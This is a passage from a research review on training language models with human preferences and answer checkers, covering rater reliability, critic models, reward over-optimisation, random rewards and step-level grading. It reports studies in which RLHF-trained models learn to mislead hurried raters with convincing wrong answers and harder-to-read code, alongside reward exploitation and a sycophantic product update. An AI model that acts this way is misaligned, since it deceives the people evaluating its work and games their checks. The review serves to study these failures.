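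Wrong programs changed too, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters had to rely on their own tests instead of reading the code. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. One of these programs passed every test the rater tried, although it passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the APPS tests but failed the rater's first test.

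In an appendix, Wen and colleagues report a small RLVR experiment in which they repeated the training with true correctness as the reward. On 160 of the questions, correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell. The false-positive rate went up much less than in the original runs. This reward did not encourage good explanations, so the reading model's arguments were unconvincing and many raters chose "unsure". A developer who compared the models by approval alone could easily have kept the one trained on the flawed reward.

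The programming reward is a weak answer check rather than a record of human preferences. Wen and colleagues chose it because raters in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all of them simple. Its correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between raters, so it is a fair stand-in for hurried people. But this makes the result as much a warning about RLVR with too few tests as about RLHF. The study also used a single time limit for each task and didn't vary the raters' skill, so it can't show how much extra time or expertise would have helped.

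### A dispute over the reading experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this work, which they had set out to build on. When they reran the reading experiment with the original code and the general reward model, the trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. They traced this to missing information. The code cut each passage to about a tenth of its length, and GPT-4o judged that some 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the passage, so it could not check whether an answer was correct and could reward only how convincing the argument sounded.

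Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B, which accepts longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Training against a general preference reward now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain depended on the passages. In the original experiment, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. This no longer happened, even without the full passages, so the newer model or the new prompts also made a difference.

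In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues defend the missing information as part of the design, because people in a hurry can't check a long passage either. They add that many developers shorten texts during training. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions neither choice.

The critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF produced the reading result. A rater with three minutes can still search the passage for a quotation, but the reward model had no passage to search, so it was a much worse judge than a hurried person. The corrected run is evidence for preference ratings, because training with a reward built from them made the model answer correctly more often once the reward model could compare the argument with the passage.

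The critique doesn't overturn all of the original finding. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether raters would find the remaining 28% of wrong answers more convincing than before. They also didn't rerun the task-specific version. The critique applies less to the programming result. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and capped the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense programs, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, which has already affected products trained on users' reactions, most famously in GPT-4o's sycophantic 2025 update.

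### When the worked solutions are unreliable too

People who struggle to judge answers to a hard task usually struggle to write good ones too. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, therefore made both the worked solutions and the comparisons unreliable. Most of their experiments use a small model in place of people. In one, a 2-billion-parameter model learned from correct solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then wrote solutions to new problems, with many mistakes. A second version of the small model learned to pick the better of two answers. Ye and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these solutions and choices. They also tested database queries and the safe handling of everyday requests, with models of up to 70 billion parameters.

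In every task, SFT made the larger model more accurate than the small one whose solutions it imitated, an effect known as weak-to-strong generalisation. But the larger model also copied some of the small one's errors, and it was still much less accurate than the same model trained on correct solutions. DPO closed little or none of that gap, and in some runs it lowered accuracy. When Ye and colleagues substituted a judge that always picked the better answer, DPO improved the model, so the unreliable comparisons were a large part of the problem.

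When the drift penalty, β, is small, the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, a case of over-optimisation. A large penalty prevents this but also preserves the errors that DPO is supposed to remove. When comparisons were unreliable, only a narrow range of penalties improved the model.

Ye and colleagues' alternative, iterative label refinement (ILR), uses comparisons to repair the worked solutions, then trains the model on them with SFT. Each round splits the solutions into two halves and trains one model on each. Each model then solves the problems in the other half, because on its own training problems it would tend to repeat memorised errors. The judge compares each new solution with the old one, and the new solution replaces the old one if the judge prefers it, up to a limit of 15% of the dataset per round. A fresh copy of the base model then trains on the repaired set. If the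 stored solution to the pens problem ends at 7.80 and the new one ends at 7.20, a single correct comparison removes the error from the data.

The judge doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work. Suppose there are 100 problems where exactly one of the two solutions is right, the old one in 50 cases and the new one in the other 50. A judge who is right 60% of the time replaces 30 wrong solutions with correct ones and 20 correct solutions with wrong ones, a net gain of ten correct solutions. Because the model starts afresh each round, it can also change as much as the new data require. The comparisons are still necessary, since the models got worse when Ye and colleagues replaced solutions without a judge.

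These are the accuracies on GSM8K with the 2-billion-parameter model as supervisor. The middle row shows cDPO, which did best after four rounds among three DPO variants with loss functions meant to work better with unreliable labels.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| cDPO | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| ILR | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

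The variants probably helped so little because such methods typically assume random errors, and the small judge's errors are systematic. ILR's lead over DPO is real but modest, at 3.8 points after four rounds, and each round requires training three models.

Ye and colleagues then ran a version with people. Online workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers to everyday requests, and 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. When asked to explain the machine-learning method called a random forest, one worker described a forest that doesn't appear on maps. A rater preferred the model's correct explanation, which then went into the data.

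ILR again did better than DPO, but DPO did improve the model before levelling off, so the finding that DPO adds nothing comes only from the experiments with simulated judges. Ye and colleagues think the requests were easy enough for people to compare responses reliably even in a minute, because the results most resemble their simulations with reliable comparisons. GPT-4o scored the final answers, so this part of the study doesn't measure correctness directly. DPO was also the only preference-training method tested, and RLHF with a separate reward model might give different results.

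### Helping the raters

The main reply to these experiments is that raters don't have to work alone. More time may not be enough by itself. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to review code. The contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each example and could run the program, but language models caught substantially more of the bugs that other contractors had planted.

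The strongest of these models, CriticGPT, writes critiques that quote a passage of code and explain what is wrong with it. It learned to do so through RLHF, which shows that preference ratings can teach a model to find errors. McAleese and colleagues had each contractor insert a subtle bug into a program, describe it, and then compare several critiques of that program, so the rater knew what a good critique had to mention. When contractors compared critiques of unmodified code, they agreed with each other less, and the models trained on their ratings were worse critics.

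On naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless", but it sometimes reports bugs that don't exist. Contractors who started from its critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, a second contractor preferred these assisted critiques to unassisted ones more than 60% of the time.

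Whether help improves a rater's verdict depends on what the rater sees. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people who checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker with web search judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

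Jain and colleagues then showed raters various parts of the AI's work on these difficult sentences. Search results with selected quotations raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's own verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right. But where it was wrong, raters did significantly worse than without help, so there was no significant overall benefit. Showing two opposing arguments, as in a debate, made no significant difference in either case.

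Majority votes from raters who saw the quotations brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of this gain, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, more experienced raters brought overall accuracy to 90.3% without help. The quotations no longer improved these raters' accuracy, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it.

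Even experts miss many of an AI judge's errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed a language model's ratings of teaching videos, after errors had been planted in some of the ratings. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Their doubts had little effect on their own ratings, which they revised in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

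Reading the same critique can also make raters agree with each other, even when they are wrong. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people read the same AI-written critique of a research paper, then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original conference reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to establish an effect, but if the effect is real, agreement between raters who read the same critique is poor evidence that they are right.

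Critiques may help less when no test can settle the question. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) reports that model-written critiques of these arguments were disproportionately weak. The raters could often tell which critiques came from a model, which may have influenced their scores. Judging a critique also takes 5 to 15 minutes on average, even for short examples.

Another approach is to have people judge an answer by its consequences instead of their first impression. *RLHS* (2025) trains models on feedback given in simulated hindsight. In an experiment with AI shopping assistants, an assistant trained this way served participants' actual interests better than one trained with ordinary RLHF, and participants rated it higher in hindsight. This works only if the consequences of a mistake become visible, and those of a subtle error in a proof may not.

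Developers already rely on model-written critiques at scale. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that coding systems at OpenAI produce more code than people can check thoroughly, so a model reviews it too. In a talk of the same name, Trębacz (2025) reported that the model reviews every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code and that more than 80% of developers' reactions are positive. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025) adds that programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the model's comments. Both figures measure whether developers accept the critiques, not whether the critiques are correct, and Trębacz lists over-reliance among the new risks. Wen and colleagues propose the more demanding test of whether such assistance helps people catch errors that training has made persuasive.

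## Experiments with reward models built from stored ratings

A reward model can mislead training even if every rater is careful. It learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it overrates some answers and underrates others. Training pushes the language model towards high scores, and the harder it pushes, the more often a high score reflects one of the reward model's mistakes. Stored ratings make this worse because they are ratings of an earlier model's answers.

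### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage from optimising a language model too hard against a reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked its scores from both the smaller models and the 6-billion-parameter one.

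Their simplest method, best-of-n, involves no training of the language model. The model writes n answers, and the small reward model picks the one with the highest score. As n grows, that score keeps rising, while true quality rises, peaks and then falls. Reinforcement learning produces the same pattern. Gao and colleagues measure the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which is the average of the quantity log(π/π₀) in RLHF's drift penalty. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The improvement in true quality follows these formulas:

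best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation counteracts that improvement. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.25. Picking the best of 10 answers gives a d of 1.18 and improves true quality by 0.83. The best of 148 gives a d of 2 and the peak improvement of 1.00. With the best of 60,000, d is 3.16 and the improvement shrinks to 0.66, although this answer scores highest of the three on the small reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

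One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with a small reward model and 0.48 with a large one. The best of 100 was about a tornado and scored 0.90 with the small model and −0.34 with the large one. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.95 with the small model and 0.55 with the large one. "True quality" in this experiment is only the large model's score, which was higher for the pothole answer than for the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves leave out any gap between the labels and what people want.

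Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and continues to do so when answers are far too long. Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. The drift penalty did no more than stopping training early would have done, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO is vulnerable to the same fall in quality.

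Quality improves very slowly as stored comparisons are added. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a simulated rater with 70 billion parameters. The highest true quality they could reach grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, though a plain logarithm fits almost as well. If the √(log M) law held exactly, doubling the improvement would require raising M to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. Aouad and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model of the problem, that no method can beat this rate with pairs chosen in advance. The proof doesn't cover ratings collected as the model changes.

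### Renewed ratings

Developers can instead ask for new ratings of the current model's answers. Most RLHF implementations still collected their preference data only once, according to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025).

Gao and colleagues estimated how much renewing the reward model during training should help. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new and equally good reward model, the final quality is β · d · log k higher than after a single round. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round of reinforcement learning to d = 7.4 would end with no net gain. Four rounds of 1.85 would each gain 1.28, or 5.1 in total.

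Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small models and a simulated rater. In the first round, the true score turned negative once the model had drifted far enough, but by the fourth it stayed positive at the same amount of drift. Some of the benefit came from more data, since the best reward models learned from the comparisons of all rounds. Using recent comparisons also helped, since a reward model trained only on the latest round, which had no more comparisons than the first, also prevented the collapse.

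The benefits shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Wolf and colleagues got the best results by starting each round from the original SFT model. When each round continued from the previous round's model, as assumed in Gao and colleagues' formula, the model could not recover from early over-optimisation.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, updating it and its reward model after every 64 comparisons. A separate reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, served as the rater. The best version of their method also selected which answers to compare, showing the rater the pair whose outcome was most uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000 stored ones. The team expects a thousandfold reduction in the labels needed once training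 reaches a million labels, but that is an extrapolation. Fresh ratings weren't enough by themselves, because earlier algorithms of this kind tend to collapse partway through training. The team prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every reward.

Better use of old ratings can achieve some of the same effect. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) repeatedly retrained the reward model on the stored ratings, giving more weight to answers that the current language model was likely to write. This improved the final language model without new ratings.

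These experiments give good reason to renew ratings, but they measure approval, mostly by simulated raters, rather than correctness. Asghari and colleagues show one mathematics problem that the model trained on stored ratings got wrong and the other model got right, but a single chosen example is weak evidence. Renewing ratings also can't correct an error that raters make consistently.

### A preference reward against an answer checker

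On this evidence, a fixed reward model looks like a poor way to improve a language model's mathematics. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that a fixed reward model did almost as well as an answer checker.

Most comparisons of RLHF and RLVR change both the prompts and the reward, but Yin and colleagues varied them separately. Every run used PPO with the same main settings and no drift penalty, and made 15 passes through 5,000 prompts. The prompts were competition problems from MATH, questions from many subjects collected from the web, or everyday chat requests. The reward came from an answer checker or a reward model without access to reference answers.

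Most runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base, Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter base model. The table shows percentage scores on MATH500 (500 problems from MATH), OlympiadBench (harder competition problems), AIME (a difficult American school competition, averaged over the 2024 to 2026 exams), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and AlpacaEval 2 (how often a judge prefers the model's chat answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for length).

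| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 38.7 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, answer checker | 79.8 | 41.3 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 38.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 43.6 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on chat prompts with the reward model improved MATH500 scores 93% as much as training with the answer checker did, and AIME scores 61% as much, even though only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. It also improved conversation far more. The same pattern appeared with the 8-billion-parameter version of the model. The chat run scored 81.0% on MATH500 and the answer-checker run 82.4%, while on AIME the chat run was slightly ahead, at 15.7% against 13.5%.

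The gap of 0.6 points on MATH500 is too small to mean anything. When Yin and colleagues repeated one of their configurations with a different random seed, the two runs differed by 2.0 points on MATH500 and 1.5 on AIME. The answer checker's lead of 2.6 points on AIME is therefore uncertain too, but it may have been growing, so longer training might favour the checker. On the 2024 and 2025 exams, the checker's run rose from 11.7% after the first pass to 16.0% after the last, while the chat run rose from 11.5% to 12.5%.

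Yin and colleagues also examined whether the models had only learned to present their answers properly. A language model sorted the wrong answers on MATH500 into reasoning errors and format errors, where the reasoning is right but the answer is in the wrong form. The researchers then applied some correcting rules and checked the format errors by hand. Before training, 26.6% of answers had reasoning errors and 1.8% had format errors. These rates fell to 20.0% and 0.8% in the chat run, and to 19.6% and 0.6% with the answer checker.

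So repaired formatting explains at most about one point of the gain. But the "reasoning errors" include answers that get stuck repeating a phrase or merely restate the problem. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model learning to finish its answers, and the published figures don't separate this from better reasoning. The analysis also covers only MATH500. On HumanEval, the mathematics run with the answer checker scored 7.3% after one pass and 81.1% after five. Yin and colleagues attribute such low early scores mostly to how quickly each run learned the response format, so learning the format may account for much of the large gains in programming. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) raises the same question about RLVR's gains outside the subject it trains on.

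In an appendix, Yin and colleagues applied the recipe to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model already trained to follow instructions. The gains in mathematics were much smaller.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.6 | 2.8 | 20.8 |
| Mathematics, answer checker | 46.8 | 3.5 | 23.3 |
| Web questions, answer checker | 42.6 | 2.2 | 23.0 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 47.8 | 3.7 | 29.9 |
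| Chat, reward model | 47.2 | 2.5 | 35.1 |

The reward model again did about as well as the answer checker, but the answer checker's gains were smaller this time. The chat run solved 18 more of the 500 problems in MATH500, and its AIME score didn't improve.

The Qwen results show a faint sign of over-optimisation. On MBPP, another set of programming tasks, accuracy fell by 2.3 to 4.2 points between the fifth and the last pass in all four runs that relied entirely on the reward model. It also fell by 3.0 points in a run whose answer checker was a small trained model, but rose by 0.5 in the run with the rule-based checker. The largest drop is only 17 problems out of 399, so the pattern could be due to chance. Each run lasted only 60 batches, and training for much longer without a drift penalty might lead to a real decline.

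Combining the rewards worked best. A model trained first with the answer checker and then with chat prompts and the reward model scored 83.2% on MATH500 and 14.7% on AIME, although it had twice as much training as the others.

These results count against Zhao and colleagues' prediction that preference data tends to suppress reasoning. Yin and colleagues didn't test Wen and colleagues' fear that the remaining wrong answers would become more persuasive.

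### Gains under random rewards

A rise in mathematics scores doesn't show that the reward taught any mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an earlier Alibaba model, with rewards assigned at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, this raised accuracy on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The review also reports that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that most of the Qwen model's gain disappeared on the 2025 AIME exam.

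Memorisation is one explanation for the gains from random rewards. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, so Qwen had probably seen many of them in pretraining. On a benchmark free of such problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) replicated the gains from random rewards on MATH500, but found that they were marginal for the version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions. The base model's starting score was probably also too low, because the test used a prompt format that didn't suit it, and some of its gain would then come from overcoming that format.

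Shao and colleagues favour a different explanation based on clipping, which keeps training stable by limiting how far one update can change a token's probability. They argue that clipping biases random updates towards habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also gives clipping a role, but concludes that under random rewards it mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. Its researchers believe their training data did not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's. Other work cited in *Checking the Checkers* attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model, because the bias from clipping is too small to carry a signal and models outside the Qwen family can improve too.

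*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to find out what a model can already do. In one experiment, the prompts were strings of random tokens, and coin tosses decided the rewards. In OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The researchers interpret this to mean that the instruction brings out useful behaviour the model already has, and that some random updates happen to strengthen it.

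Yin and colleagues don't report a run with random rewards, so it is unclear how much of the chat run's 7.6-point gain on MATH500 would have appeared without informative rewards. Several other results suggest that training mostly drew out ability the model already had. After a single pass of four batches, the chat run had reached 77.2% and made about three quarters of its final gain. Only about 220 prompts in the entire pool were about mathematics. Given two tries at each AIME problem, the untrained model solved 12.1% of the problems at least once, slightly more than the 11.7% that the chat-trained model solved in one try.

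The answer checker may not have taught the model much either. The model trained with it scored 14.3% on AIME, which is between the untrained model's results with two tries and with four (17.2%). With 32 tries per problem, the untrained model solved 33.3% of the 90 AIME problems, the chat run 36.7% and the checker's run 38.9%, so the two runs solved three and five more problems than the untrained model. On the 2026 exam alone, the untrained model did better than both. If neither reward taught much, it isn't surprising that the two runs did about equally well, and their near-tie on MATH500 is weak evidence about which reward would better teach the model mathematics it can't yet do.

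Memorised problems are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Alibaba released the Qwen3 models in 2025, before the 2026 exam, and both the chat run and the checker's run beat the untrained model on that exam in a single attempt. The Llama results also partly support this, because random rewards have tended to do little for Llama models on MATH500, while the chat and checker rewards both produced small gains there. I would change my reading of these results if someone repeated the chat run with shuffled reward scores and MATH500 stayed near 71.6%.

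### What the reward model could recognise

The reward model's scores might also have reflected which answers were correct. Yin and colleagues used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which its developers built on a language model twice the size of the one being trained. Yin and colleagues describe its training data only as human preferences, but the developers credit "human-AI synergy" for curating the data in the title of their own paper, so it is not a record of ordinary people's quick impressions. A model trained on a lot of mathematics can also learn from preference labels that correct solutions tend to be preferred, and then apply this to problems no rater saw. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may encode something about correctness in this way.

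The best test of this is the pair of runs that used the same 5,000 mathematics problems in the same order and differed only in the reward. Training with the reward model raised scores by 7.2 points on MATH500, compared with 8.2 for the checker, by 4.8 on AIME, compared with 6.6, and by only 0.1 on OlympiadBench, compared with 2.6. These results fit a reward model that can recognise correct solutions to ordinary problems but not to very hard ones. They would also fit one with little mathematical ability that merely rewards careful, complete answers.

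A result with a smaller reward model makes the second possibility more plausible. Yin and colleagues repeated the chat run with a 3-billion-parameter reward model from the same series, built on Llama 3.2. A Llama 3.2 model of that size solves only 43.6% of MATH500 on its own, yet the Qwen model reached 78.6% with this reward model, and its AIME score was no worse than with the larger one. Judging an answer can be easier than finding one, so this result isn't decisive. Yin and colleagues don't report how often the reward model scores a correct solution above an incorrect one to the same problem, which would be a direct measurement.

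The experiment shows what a modern reward model can do with stored preference data, but not that the impressions of hurried raters would have had the same effect.

### Comparisons labelled by correctness

If the reward model did well because its labels tracked correctness, developers might do better still by checking correctness directly. For code, they can do this by running the program. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a language model split known solutions into separate functions and write tests for each function. The model in training then wrote its own versions. The researchers labeled each program by whether it passed the original tests, and each function by whether it passed the tests written for it.

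Their training method, a variant of Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), is closely related to DPO but learns from answers individually labelled good or bad, without pairing them. It did better than DPO and than ordinary KTO, which used labels for whole programs only. The gains were small in absolute terms, so reliable labels evidently don't guarantee much progress. On the hard part of BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 5.4%, and DPO left its score unchanged. The new method beat ordinary KTO by 11.5% in relative terms, but because scores were so low, the difference was less than one percentage point.

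In the more informative experiment, Nechnech and colleagues kept the method and the format but replaced each function's test results with verdicts from a language model that judged the code. The judge agreed moderately well with the tests but reported too many failures, so training penalised functions that worked, and the trained models got worse. Since the format hadn't changed, the decline must have come from the source of the labels.

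A model's judgement can still help where no check is available. As the first section explained, a model trained with RLVR learns nothing from a group of attempts that are all right or all wrong. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to compare the attempts in these groups two at a time and decide which has the better reasoning. Such a judge could rank a sound solution to the pens problem above the 60-pence one, although both end at 7.20.

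To save time, the method compares each new attempt with only the best, the worst and the middle one so far. With 16 attempts, that takes fewer than 48 comparisons instead of 120. A Bradley-Terry model turns the results into scores between 0 and 1, which serve as the reward. If the answer checker marks some attempts in a group right and others wrong, its verdicts remain the reward for that group. Zhou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral AI this way, with a specialist mathematics model, DeepSeekMath-V2, as the main judge. The method beat ordinary RLVR by 7.6% on average in competition mathematics and programming, and training was 27% to 41% faster.

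These labels have the same format as a human rater's, but they come from a specialist judge that examines the reasoning in answers the current model has just written. They are still opinions. When every attempt is wrong, the best-rated one still gets a reward of 1, so training makes a wrong answer more likely. A judge that favors confident prose would also reward persuasive errors, much as a hurried person does.

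Zhou and colleagues' judge improved training in *Reasoning Arena*, where it was used only when the answer checker did not distinguish between the attempts. This also worked better than using the judge for everything. Nechnech and colleagues' judge was used differently in the programming experiment, replacing test results that were already available and more accurate, and it harmed training.

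## Experiments that compare grading each step with grading the answer

Zhou and colleagues' judge compared whole lines of reasoning. Process supervision grades each step, but a person may need minutes to find the first error in a solution, while a program can check the final number at once. Jia and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a model can learn from grades on final answers with only moderately more data than step grades require. Experiments have to show whether step grading is worth the extra work in practice, and whether it makes models right more often or only makes the reasoning behind right answers sounder.

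### Faulty steps behind right answers

Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K's school math problems. Their process-based methods were SFT on worked solutions and training with a PRM. In the purely outcome-based method, the model saw only five worked examples, all in its prompt. It then wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those that reached the right final answer, and repeated the cycle. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning called expert iteration.

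At test time each model again wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. Human raters then looked for faulty steps in each model's solutions to 200 problems it had answered correctly.

| Training | Choice among solutions | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
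| SFT | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| SFT, then final answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| SFT | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| SFT, then final answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| SFT | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| SFT, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Final-answer training got almost as many answers right as SFT, although it needs only one to four tokens of human-written text per question, compared with hundreds for a worked solution. But Uesato and colleagues report a higher rate of faulty solutions for the best model trained directly on final answers (12.4%) than for their best process-based method (3.8%). They conclude that sound reasoning requires process feedback or a reward model that imitates it.

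The table supports a narrower conclusion, that rewarding final answers didn't noticeably harm reasoning a model had already learned from worked solutions, but didn't teach sound reasoning to a model without them. The model that had never trained on worked solutions had a faulty step in 12.4% of its right answers. The share was only 3.7% when the model was trained on worked solutions before final-answer training and an ORM chose the answer.

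The counts of faulty steps are also rough, because two raters often disagreed. If both had to find a fault, the 12.4% falls to 2.1%, about four problems in 200, and the 3.8% falls to 0.5%, or one problem. If one rater was enough, the figures are 22.8% and 7.1%. The first figure is three or four times the second either way, but some of the faults are only bad wording. In one example, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model correctly works out that he uses six masks a day, then writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", and still gets the right total for two days.

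The PRM's labels came from annotators who marked the first major mistake in each solution, with a reference solution for comparison. After cleaning, the dataset had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

The ORM had no step labels, yet its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. A likely reason is that many solutions begin with the same correct steps and most of those solutions reach the right answer, so the ORM learns to give such steps high scores. Uesato and colleagues add that recognising a correct step may be easier for the model than working out the answer. The pattern also held for the last step alone, so mistakes made after the graded step aren't the only cause.

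This helps explain why, when Uesato and colleagues trained the model without worked solutions, using the ORM's scores instead of the final answers directly cut the share of right answers with a faulty step from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that the finding may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer. In a subject where bad reasoning often does, an ORM would learn to give it high scores.

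### Choosing among answers

Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH. The annotators knew the final answer but did not see a reference solution that might have biased them towards one method. They stopped labelling each solution at the first incorrect step.

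Most of the solutions the labellers saw had wrong answers but high scores from the current process reward model (PRM), so each almost certainly contained an error that the PRM had missed. Lightman and colleagues retrained the PRM after each round of labelling and used it to pick the next batch. In a smaller simulation, choosing convincing wrong answers made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" compared a process reward model (PRM), trained on grades for each step, with an outcome reward model (ORM), trained on grades for the final answer. The test used the 500 problems now known as MATH500. A solver built on GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem, and each reward model picked one. The PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. The ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the PRM's lead over both grew with the number of solutions.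 On 234 questions from recent mathematics, physics and chemistry exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%. The PRM also picked a correct solution to a trigonometry problem that the solver got right only about once in a thousand attempts.

Lightman and colleagues showed that step labels produce a PRM that is better at judging finished solutions. Readers often take this as proof that step grades teach models to reason better, but the solver stayed the same throughout, and the researchers deliberately didn't train it against the PRM. Their test therefore doesn't show whether the PRM would also make a good training reward. Choosing among answers can only return something the solver would have written anyway, whereas training can move the solver towards whatever the PRM overrates.

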